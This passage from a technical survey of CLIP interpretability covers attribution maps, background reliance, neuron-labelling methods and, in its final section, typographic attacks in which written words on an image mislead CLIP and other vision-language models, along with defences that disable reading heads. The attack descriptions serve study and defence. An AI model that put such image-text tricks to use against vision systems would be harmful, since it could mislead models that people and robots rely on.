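| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 83% | 81% | 83% | 85% |

Grad-ECLIP's decline is expected because a first-order map cannot assign different regions to different words. Moeller and colleagues' method did best with several objects, but it failed to rank patches and words correctly in Baniecki and colleagues' insertion and deletion test on COCO, where FIxLIP did well.

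In their own tests, Moeller and colleagues found that their method identified important patches better than several alternatives. They removed parts of only one input, whereas Baniecki and colleagues removed parts of both. Baniecki and colleagues' test also depends on the effects of single patches and words and on interactions within each input, all of which Moeller and colleagues' method omits.

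Both tests are biased. FIxLIP learns its values from masked inputs, so a test with masked inputs favours it. The picture test assumes that CLIP matches every word with the right object, so it would penalise an explanation that correctly showed CLIP making a wrong match. A method's rank is therefore informative only alongside what the test measures. The pairwise values are useful for finding which region matches a word, but predicting how the score changes when parts of both inputs are masked also requires the other effects.

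### Masking whole regions and measuring reliance on the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, mask regions instead of single patches. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance, groups patches with similar embeddings into a few clusters, for example seven. It then stops the model from attending to one cluster in every layer and head, and measures how far the score falls. If $s$ is the original score and $s_k$ the score without cluster $k$, the cluster's importance is

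$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Drops of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are harder to interpret when removing a cluster raises the score, because its drop is then negative. For example, drops of 0.06, −0.03 and −0.02 add up to only 0.01, so the weights become 6, −3 and −2.

On ImageNet, the method scored 0.181 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.418 for insertion (higher is better), compared with 0.246 and 0.384 for Grad-ECLIP. It blocks attention to patches instead of blacking them out or blurring them, but CLIP wasn't trained on images with missing tokens either. It also gives every patch in a cluster the same value, so the map can't show which part of a cluster matters.

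Agarwal and colleagues use the maps to sort classification errors. They make a map for the wrong class the model chose and compare it with outlines of the object and background from GroundedSAM, an automatic segmentation system. An error counts as background-driven if the map overlaps more with the background than with the object. On CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into easy and hard backgrounds, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. But the share of errors that counted as background-driven was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In many of the others, the model confused similar animals, so a fall in accuracy on unusual backgrounds does not by itself show that the background caused it.

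The researchers then built COVAR, a benchmark with more controlled changes. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 backgrounds. They also varied size, viewpoint, position and orientation, bringing the total to 396,000 images. The table shows 5 of the 18 models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, changed size | Background-driven errors |
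|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| DataComp ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| DataComp ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| LAION ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP 2 SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |

The error columns give shares of all errors, so a model can have a high share because it makes few errors of other kinds. With new backgrounds, background-driven errors made up 25.3% of SigLIP 2's errors. That is about 9% of all images, compared with about 7% for OpenAI's model, so SigLIP 2 made slightly more of these errors even though it was more accurate.

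Agarwal and colleagues conclude that larger models do not necessarily depend less on the background, but that smaller patches reduce this dependence. The measurement could partly explain the effect of patch size. ViT-B/32 divides the image into far fewer patches, so its maps follow an object's outline less closely and spill into the background. The same problem affects small objects and may exaggerate the increase in background dependence when object size changes. Checking the maps against images with the background removed would help separate the model's errors from those of the method.

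### Tracing descriptions and captions to words

Attribution can also explain how a score reflects a single distinction. Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024), in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, distinguish descriptions, which replace an image for people who can't see it, from captions, which add information to it. On Concadia, a dataset of 96,918 images with both kinds of text, CLIP gave the description the higher score in 49.4% of cases, no better than chance.

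The researchers fine-tuned CLIP to prefer descriptions over captions and to represent the distinction between them in one subspace, a limited set of directions within an activation vector. They ran the model on an image and its caption, but replaced the part of the activation in this subspace with its value for the description. The training objective rewarded a higher similarity score after this replacement, and a lower score after the reverse replacement. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the model preferred the description in about 86% of cases.

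They then divided the score among the words using integrated gradients, the first-order method that Moeller and colleagues extend to pairs. Counting only the gradients that pass through the subspace shows how each word affects the distinction. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix, his name raised the overall score, but its contribution through the subspace was negative. The name fits the picture but is more typical of a caption than of a description.

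Across 420 different tokens, the values through the subspace had a correlation of 0.23 with human ratings of how easily a word evokes a mental image, compared with 0.03 for values that bypassed it. For ratings of concreteness, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.10. A model fine-tuned without the subspace objective showed no such contrast, which suggests that the objective concentrated the distinction in the subspace. However, the correlations are weak, and because fine-tuning produced the subspace, it doesn't show whether or where the original CLIP represents the purpose of a text.

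## Using the shared space to name units and find errors in other vision models

A ResNet trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 classes has no text encoder, so its neurons can't be compared with words directly, but images can link the two. If a neuron responds to certain photographs, and CLIP matches those photographs with the word "stripes", then "stripes" is a candidate label for the neuron. Any errors CLIP makes in matching photographs with words end up in the labels.

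### Labelling a neuron with CLIP-Dissect

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compared each neuron's activation maps with outlines that people had drawn in a dataset called Broden. It could therefore find only concepts that Broden contained. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the outlines with CLIP's similarity scores. Their method needs a set of unlabelled probing images and a list of concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words:

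1. Embed the $N$ images and $M$ concepts with CLIP, and store all their dot products in an $N \times M$ matrix.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each, averaged over positions.
3. Compare the neuron's activations with every column of the matrix and pick the concept that matches best.

The measure used in step 3 starts from the set $B$ of images that activate the neuron most:

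$$\text{score}(t) = \log\prod_{x\in B}p(t\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the match between image $x$ and concept $t$, which CLIP-Dissect computes with a softmax over all concepts. The formula is a weighted form of pointwise mutual information, which CLIP's scores approximate.

Suppose the two images that most activate a neuron have match scores of 0.9 and 0.8 for "stripes", and 0.9 and 0.1 for "zebra". The products are 0.72 and 0.09, so the method names the neuron "stripes". (Real scores are much smaller, because the softmax makes the scores for all concepts add up to 1.)

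The second term corrects for concepts that fit almost any set of images. CLIP-Dissect estimates $p(t)$ by averaging the same product over every neuron in the layer. If "animal" matches both images with 0.9, its product is 0.81, higher than that of "stripes". With $\lambda = 1$, however, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the product to this average. If "animal" averages 0.6 across the layer and "stripes" only 0.1, the ratios are 1.35 for "animal" and 7.2 for "stripes". The correction can also be too strong. If "zebra" averages 0.01, its ratio is 9, the highest of the three, even though it fits only one of the two images.

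Since the right size for $B$ is unclear, the final version gives each image a degree of membership $m$, which falls from 0.998 for the most active image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for the rest. The factor $p(t\mid x)$ becomes $1-m+m\,p(t\mid x)$. This keeps a single poorly matching image from pushing the product to zero.

### Tests with known answers

Each output neuron of a classifier stands for a known class, so these neurons offer a clear test of naming methods. With ImageNet's class names as the concept list and its validation images as probes, CLIP-Dissect labelled 95.0% of a ResNet-50's output neurons correctly. Plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP scores got 15.9% right, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58% of the output neurons tested and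 Network Dissection for 44%, even though Network Dissection also had the outlines drawn by people.

Hidden neurons have no ground-truth labels, so Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate how well labels fitted the ten images that most activated each neuron. The average rating was 3.57 out of 5, but random words got 2.61, so the raters were rather lenient.

CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron correctly even when none of the probing images shows the concept. Using CIFAR-100 images, which include no dogs or birds, it gave the right breed to 46 of 118 output neurons for dogs and the right species to 22 of 59 for birds. For example, it identified the neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. These labels can be checked because each output neuron's class is known. For a hidden neuron, it would be hard to tell a correct label of this kind from a mistaken association.

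Mistakes of this kind occur in early layers. One neuron in a ResNet-152 got the label "zebra", though it probably detects stripes, and another got "underwater", though it probably detects blue. Human annotators also labeled the second neuron "underwater". A neuron that responds to white backgrounds got an unrelated label, because CLIP is not very sensitive to such backgrounds.

### What the most active images leave out

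Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set the neurons of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation image. The top 100 images, the ones CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of the total change on average. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top 50% for 77%.

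One neuron responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs. A label based on the top images misses the dogs. A linear explanation instead predicts the activation on any image as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

A SigLIP model, with its scale and offset refitted to ImageNet labels, estimates the probability $P(c_i\mid x)$ that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. SigLIP suits this better than CLIP because it scores each concept separately. A sparse regression narrows down the concepts. A search then adds them one at a time, up to ten, as long as each improves the prediction enough.

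To test an explanation, the researchers had a different SigLIP model predict the neuron's activations on new images from the explanation alone. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and real activations in the second-to-last layer (for the transformers, the last MLP).

| Network and training data | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.38 |
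| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A stricter test on the ResNet-50 replaced each neuron's activation in the running network with the predicted value. A score of 1 means the loss on each image stays the same, and 0 means the prediction is no better than the neuron's average activation. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the better labels miss most of what the neurons contribute.

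### Asking people to check the labels

Most human evaluations show raters a neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits, so raters can't tell when a label is too broad. For example, if a neuron responds only to dalmatians, the label "dog" would get a perfect score because it fits all the top images, even though most dogs don't activate the neuron.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore had people mark which images contain the named concept, and estimated how well these marks correlate with the neuron's activation over the whole ImageNet validation set. Showing every image to three raters would cost about $600 per label. Two changes cut this to $0.72.

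Choosing the images selectively reduced the work more, giving the same accuracy with about one-thirtieth as many images. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. The researchers therefore drew images more often if both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate for the concept were far from their averages, then gave these images less weight in the calculation to compensate.

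The other change dealt with mistakes by raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time in a pilot study. For a rare concept, wrong marks can outnumber right ones. If 1% of images contain the concept and two raters both mark an image, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

$$\frac{0.87^2\times 0.01}{0.87^2\times 0.01+0.13^2\times 0.99}\approx 0.31$$

that the concept is really there. The researchers also tried SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability. If SigLIP gives 50%, the same two marks raise it to 98%.

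The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks. Each label was a single concept, and two raters judged 90 images for every label. INVERT, one of the five methods, picks labels from the dataset's classes. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and MAIA use language models to write descriptions, and MAIA can also generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. The first two columns of results use the fixed 1% starting probability, and the last column also includes results with SigLIP's estimates.

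| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Average, both starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| DnD | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Linear explanations scored highest in every comparison, even when limited to one concept. On the transformer, they led CLIP-Dissect by about 0.03 with the fixed starting probability and 0.05 with SigLIP's estimates. SigLIP also supplied the concept probabilities used to produce linear explanations, so some of the 0.05 lead may reflect agreement with SigLIP. Standard errors were up to 0.02, so the 0.03 lead is uncertain based on this network alone.

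Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model methods did worse because their descriptions of top images are too specific and vary in quality between neurons. The study covered only late layers of ImageNet classifiers, and crowd workers may not recognise concepts that require expert knowledge.

### Contrast images and generated images

Top images can also mislead because they share things that have nothing to do with the neuron. The images that activate a spider-web neuron usually show a spider too. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each active image with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the CLIP embeddings of the pair, the method computes

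$$v = x^+ - \gamma\,(x^+\cdot x^-)\,x^-$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much of the shared content it removes. Suppose "web" points along (1, 0) and "spider" along (0, 1), the active image is at (0.6, 0.8) and the contrast image at (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores 0.8 and "web" 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is (0.6, 0), and "web" wins. The method adds up these vectors over 30 pairs, weighted by activation, and picks the label with the highest dot product.

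For a real neuron of this kind, the method gave the label "spider web" where older ones gave "spider". Bouanani and colleagues tested 200 units in each of two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders, taking labels from the ImageNet-21k class names. They generated images of each label and measured the unit's activation on them as a share of its highest activation on real images. The new method scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher than CLIP-Dissect, for example 34.4% against 31.1% on ResNet-50. But linear explanations predicted activations across real images better, with an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.24. Which method is best depends on whether a label should name what activates a unit strongly or predict its response to any image.

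Subtraction can also remove the concept itself. The contrast images for an elephant feature showed other animals from the same habitat, and the label became "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where the active and contrast images had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. With diagnoses as the candidate labels, full subtraction gave a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect.

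Another approach lets the list of labels grow. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names. A language model uses the scores so far to propose a new label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on these pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the best labels, and the method keeps the highest-scoring label. For one neuron, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels came from outside the starting vocabulary.

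One benchmark tests how well a neuron's activation separates generated pictures of its label from a control set. LINE's labels had an average area under the curve of 0.95 over six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. The benchmark uses the same image generator as LINE, and with a different generator LINE's score fell but stayed ahead. On real photographs, the correlation between activations and SigLIP's scores for LINE's labels was only 0.047. CLIP-Dissect reached 0.024, and DnD reached 0.041 despite a software error that affected its results on transformers. Pictures generated from a label can evidently activate a neuron strongly even when the label is almost useless for predicting the neuron's response to ordinary images.

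### Labels across the layers of vision transformers

Individual labels are unreliable, but large numbers of them can show how a network is organised. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to all 12 layers of four vision transformers: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images) and CLIP. They labelled the 768 outputs of each layer's MLP and sorted the labels into categories such as colours, textures and objects.

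Colours were the most common category in the first layer and almost absent from the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had roughly twice as many. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 units had the label "green", whereas labels in late layers usually appeared only once or twice. An independent model trained on human ratings of image complexity also gave lower complexity scores to the top images of early units than to those of late units.

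CLIP-Dissect tends to give early units labels that are too object-like, so this bias is unlikely to explain why so many of them were labelled with colours. The selection of labels is less convincing, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept units whose match was above their layer's average, which retains about 40% of them however good or bad the labels are. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units had labels for activities such as fishing. This may be because captions often mention activities, but a CLIP model also did the labelling and may itself favour them. Fine-tuning on birds or blood cells generally reduced the number of different concepts and shifted them towards the new task.

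### When the labeller and the test share an error

CLIP can give "beak" a high score for birds whose beaks are out of view, so a neuron that responds to feathers could get the label "beak". A test that uses the same CLIP model to find images of beaks would repeat the error and wrongly confirm the label.

This is why Oikarinen and Weng used one model to write linear explanations and another to test them. Both were SigLIP models, but linear explanations kept their advantage when tested with a model from a different family. The advantage is therefore less likely to come from an error peculiar to SigLIP, though models trained on similar web captions can still share associations. LINE replaces CLIP's similarity scores with generated pictures, but its generator, Stable Diffusion XL, processes prompts with CLIP text encoders.

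The concept list also limits the labels. Enlarging CLIP-Dissect's list from 3,000 to 20,000 words brought the labels of output neurons clearly closer to the true class names. Setting a minimum score can filter out poor matches. With the minimum that Oikarinen and Weng suggest, 78% of the neurons they examined in a ResNet-50 count as interpretable. The other neurons may have no simple role, or the list may lack the right word for them.

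Researchers can check a neuron's label directly by choosing test images and measuring the neuron's activations. For example, to decide between "zebra" and "stripes", they can show the network striped shirts, which should activate the neuron only if "stripes" is right.

### Mapping another model into CLIP space

Labelling neurons one at a time misses concepts that are spread over many of them. Moayeri and colleagues took a different route in *Text-To-Concept* (2023), which translates a whole image representation into CLIP's space. If $h(x)$ is another model's representation of image $x$ and $f(x)$ is CLIP's embedding, one fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to minimise

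$$\sum_x \lVert W h(x) + b - f(x)\rVert^2$$

This requires images but no captions. The translated vectors can be compared with any text embedding, which turns an ordinary vision model into a zero-shot classifier, in some cases a more accurate one than CLIP. In 2024, Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the idea to single components. They split the representations of vision transformers such as DINOv2 into contributions from their parts and mapped each contribution into CLIP space, where they could describe it with text, much as TextSpan does for CLIP's heads.

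A close fit shows that the other model's representation predicts CLIP's embedding, but the model may not represent everything in the translated vector. For example, a model might recognise lemons but ignore colour. If most lemons in the training images are yellow, the map learns to turn "lemon" into a CLIP vector that also contains yellow. The translated embedding then scores high with "yellow" even for a green lemon. Held-out images from the same collection would not reveal this error, but images that break the usual association, such as photos of green lemons, would.

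A map that fits the sum of several components may still be wrong for the individual components. Suppose two components always write $(a, s)$ and $(b, -s)$. Their sum is $(a+b, 0)$, so fitting $W$ to the sum does not constrain how it treats the second coordinate, even though this affects the description of each component. Balasubramanian and colleagues reduce this freedom by encouraging their maps to preserve lengths and angles. Ablation is still needed to test whether a component has the role in its description.

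### Describing the images a classifier gets wrong

Researchers can also use the shared space to describe a model's errors without examining its internals. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses images' embeddings, true labels and the classifier's predictions to find groups of similar images that the classifier often gets wrong. It then finds text that distinguishes each group from the rest of its class. Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 known groups of errors in a benchmark, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

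VisDiff, by Dunlap and colleagues (2023), describes how two sets of images differ, such as the photographs a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A language model generates candidate differences from captions of images in both sets, and CLIP ranks the candidates by how well their similarity scores separate the sets. A candidate can rank highly because it is correlated with the errors, even if it doesn't cause them. If the description is "dogs in snow", testing the classifier on new photographs of the same breeds with and without snow would show whether snow makes it fail more often.

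## Written words in images: locating and removing the reading mechanism

If an explanation of CLIP correctly identifies the parts that cause an error, changing those parts should correct the error without much other damage. Typographic attacks, in which CLIP classifies an image by the text written on it instead of the object shown, are a convenient test because the error is easy to produce. In OpenAI's 2021 experiments, dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify it as a "piggy bank", because the multimodal neuron for piggy banks also responds to dollar signs.

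Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, reports that accuracy dropped by an average of 26% across the 99 vision-language models tested on SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs with written labels. In the SCAM tests, text added by computer, which most of the tests below also use, had much the same effect as handwriting.

### Why training on captions rewards reading

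Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name because the two often appear together, as on products, signs and labels. The caption of a photographed jar is likely to repeat the word on its label, so an encoder that can read the label can more easily pick the right caption. Reading can help even when the label names something else, because people who post a picture of an apple with "iPad" written on it will probably include that word in the caption.

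Materzyńska and colleagues also compared ImageNet photographs with pictures of the class names in plain letters, using only the image encoder. The correct name was the closest match for 10.6% of photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance, so the encoder places a written word somewhat closer to the things it names. In another test, CLIP matched a picture of a string with the correct one of 20,000 text strings for 76% of real words and 62% of random letter sequences. CLIP can read meaningless strings, so reading may be partly separate from recognising objects.

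### Removing spelling from the final embedding

Materzyńska and colleagues tried to separate the two with a matrix $W$ that maps the 512 numbers of a ViT-B/32 embedding to 256. Let $x$ be a photograph, $y$ its class caption, $w$ a random word and $x^{+}$ the photograph with that word written on it. Using CLIP's contrastive loss $L$ for every pair, they minimised

$$L(x,y) + L(x^{+},y) + L(x^{+},x) - L(x^{+},w) + \gamma\,\lVert \mathbb{I} - WW^{\top}\rVert$$

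The first three terms pull the photograph towards its caption and towards its altered copy. The fourth pushes the altered copy away from the added word. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, keeps $W$ close to orthogonal. Without it, ImageNet accuracy fell to 12.9%. A square orthogonal matrix would leave every cosine unchanged, so $W$ can remove spelling information only by dropping dimensions.

The projection removed nearly all the spelling information, and CLIP now matched only 1.4% of pictured words with the right text. Accuracy rose modestly on ImageNet photographs with an added word, from 33.0% to 40.6%, but fell substantially on unaltered photographs, from 56.7% to 50.4%. Because the projection works on the finished embedding, it does not show which parts of the network put the word there.

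### Switching off heads that attend to text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token after every layer of OpenCLIP models, one probe for the object and another for the added word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the layers and ended above 99%. Attention blocks raised the probes' accuracy while MLPs tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the reading mechanism among the attention heads.

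They score head $h$ in layer $l$ by how much of the class token's attention to the patches falls on text, averaged over a set $D$ of images:

$$T_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{text}}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i\ge 1}\alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}$$

If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to a patch with text and 0.2 to another patch, its score on that image is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The images are 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre, so a head that always attends to the bottom would score high too. The search that follows can filter out such heads, because it uses words at random positions:

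1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Take the next head and set what it writes to the class token to zero, leaving the patch tokens alone.
3. Measure accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without added words.
4. Skip the head if accuracy on the attacked images does not rise. Otherwise leave it off, provided that accuracy on clean images stays within one point of the original.
5. Stop when the loss on clean images reaches one point, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

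The search needs labelled images but no gradients. For the "words blurred" column of the results table, Hufe and colleagues left the model unchanged and blurred the text that a text detector found. Reading accuracy is the share of pictured words that the model picks correctly from a short list.

| Model | Heads off | Attacked images | Attacked, words blurred | Clean images | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
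| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Dyslexify raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points on attacked images and lowered it by less than one point on clean ones. The largest loss on other clean datasets was 1.7 points, for ViT-L at classifying aircraft types. (The 29 heads switched off in ViT-L are 7.6% of its 384. Hufe and colleagues give 10.1%, which assumes 12 heads per layer instead of 16.) The method also worked on a medical model based on ViT-L. On one set of skin lesion images, added words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it back to 81.4%.

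Blurring the words protected every model better than Dyslexify did, and it changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points. Blurring has to be done for every image, while switching off heads adds no work once the search is done. Someone who only wants protection might still prefer blurring. Dyslexify is more interesting as a test of whether the heads do what their scores suggest.

### Finding the heads without class labels

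Attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what it copies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore take the copied content into account. They draw a random direction $u$ in the head's output space and write $V_i$ for the dot product of $u$ with what the head would copy from token $i$. The head's output along $u$ is $F=\sum_i\alpha_i V_i$. Increasing the raw attention score of token $i$, before the softmax, changes $F$ at a rate of

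$$\alpha_i\,(V_i - F)$$

The text score is the average positive rate over text patches, divided by the sum of that average and the average over other patches. If the earlier head, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has $V_i$ of 0 for the class token, 2 for the text patch and 1 for the other patch, then $F$ is 0.8, the rates for the two patches are 0.36 and 0.04, and the text score is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If the two patches' values were swapped, the text score would be 0.26. Dyslexify would give the head 0.6 in both cases.

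Liu and colleagues average the score over many random directions and 1,280 images with text added in the margins. They examine the last fifth of the layers and select heads that score, by default, one standard deviation above their layer's mean. This takes less than a minute per model. They justify using random directions by proving that, given enough of them, at least one will probably isolate the text. But the average includes the directions that don't isolate it, so the proof does not explain why the average works. The average may just measure how strongly text patches stand out in what a head copies.

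*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* uses a transcoder to learn directions instead of drawing them at random. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to one head, and a joint decoder predicts the attention block's output. The method then computes each feature's Clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate it. Text features have low Clarity because the images that activate them may have nothing in common except writing. The method selects heads whose average Clarity is at least one standard deviation below their layer's mean. This selection requires neither class labels nor images with added text.

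This selection can fail if the same few words appear across the scoring images. CLIP embeds images with the same written word close together, which makes text features look as coherent as features for objects. In ViT-B/16, the rank correlation between the Clarity scores and the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 when the added text came from a set of five words. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which learned without captions, avoided the problem.

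The text score also works without learned features. In the same study, a version that uses gradients directly ranked the heads slightly better than the feature-based version, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.57 in ViT-B/16. Separate features for each head did help the Clarity method, which reached 0.71 with them and 0.49 with features shared between heads.

### Gains and costs compared

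Both 2026 methods make the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads, so the heads copy nothing from the patches. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* reports improvements of "up to 46.9%", meaning percentage points, with up to 1% accuracy loss, on five CLIP variants and four benchmarks. The largest gain was for ViT-H/14, which rose from 39.4% to 86.2% on photographs of objects with sticky notes. Because this test used few photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 39.4 to 54.4 points. The smallest gain was 6.4 points, and its interval includes zero.

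The 1% loss is an average over the five models. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points on clean images. A gated version reduces this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on images without text. The gated version protects slightly less well, and it is not fully label-free because the researchers tuned its threshold on labelled attack images.

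Joseph and colleagues suppressed features instead of heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of ViT-B/32 and turned down features whose top-activating images show text. This can remove information about text without showing which head supplied it. They claim the best protection of any method at the time, while the 2026 label-free study describes their results as comparable to those of Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method that trains an extra token in the caption.

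The table compares the methods. Except for the projection, gains are measured on RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 attack images, and averaged over five model sizes. Changes on clean images are measured on ImageNet-100.

| Method | Unit changed | Labels needed | Gain under attack | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | Final embedding | Classes | +7.6 points (ImageNet) | −6.4 points (ImageNet) |
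| Defense-Prefix | Caption | Classes | +8.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Joseph and colleagues | Features in the residual stream | None to train the autoencoder | Similar to Defense-Prefix | – |
| Hufe and colleagues | Attention heads | Classes | +13.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Late attention heads | Position of added text | +16.6 points | −0.5 points |
| Label-free, using Clarity | Late attention heads | None | +14.8 points | −1.0 points |
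| Label-free, with gate | Late attention heads | Classes, for the threshold | +12.6 points | −0.2 points |

Differences of one or two points between the last four rows mean little, because the studies used different test conditions. On the sticky-note photographs, for example, the two 2026 papers report average accuracies of 51.3% and 45.6% for the same unmodified models.

### What the repairs show about where CLIP reads

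An attention head can attend to text without affecting the result, so Hufe and colleagues varied how much their selected heads copy from the image patches to the class token. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value between 0 and 1 and scaled its attention to the patches so that the total stayed at 1. The less the heads copied from the patches, the less often the attack succeeded. This is good evidence that these heads carry written words into the class token, which a TextSpan label about letters could not have shown.

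As another control, the label-free study suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each set as large as the selected one. On average, this changed accuracy under attack by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, while suppressing the selected heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Some random sets did well, though, and in ViT-bigG/14 the best one came within 0.2 points of the selected heads. Suppressing random sets also lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, much more than suppressing the selected heads did.

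These experiments show that the selected heads matter, but not that CLIP reads only through them. After Dyslexify, ViT-bigG still picked the right word from a short list 54.5% of the time. Blurred text covers the same part of the object without a legible word, so comparing against it gives a rough estimate of how much of an attack's remaining effect comes from the word itself. In ViT-B, switching off the heads came within two points of blurring the text. In ViT-g it fell 11 points short, so the words probably still reached the embedding by other routes.

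Changes elsewhere in the network can also work. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) steered circuits for written words in a vision transformer, which reduced the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%. Interventions in early layers also helped. In ViT-B, the head that Dyslexify scores highest is in layer 6, outside the layers that the 2026 methods search. Even so, Dyslexify and Liu and colleagues' method made similar gains on RTA-100 with this model (12.0 and 12.4 points, respectively).

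"Reading" may also be too specific a label for what the heads do. When the label-free study replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 hardly changed (correlation 0.98). A blank border identified the influential heads almost as well as real words did. In ViT-H/14, borders without text worked much worse. Some of the "text heads" in ViT-B/16 may therefore respond to anything along the edge of an image.

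### Tasks that need the text

A model that ignores writing is a poor choice for recognising products by their labels or finding a street sign. Dyslexify lowered reading accuracy by 12 to 31 points with the short word list and by 9 to 20 points with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where manipulation by text is a greater risk than the inability to read. The label-free study leaves this loss for future work.

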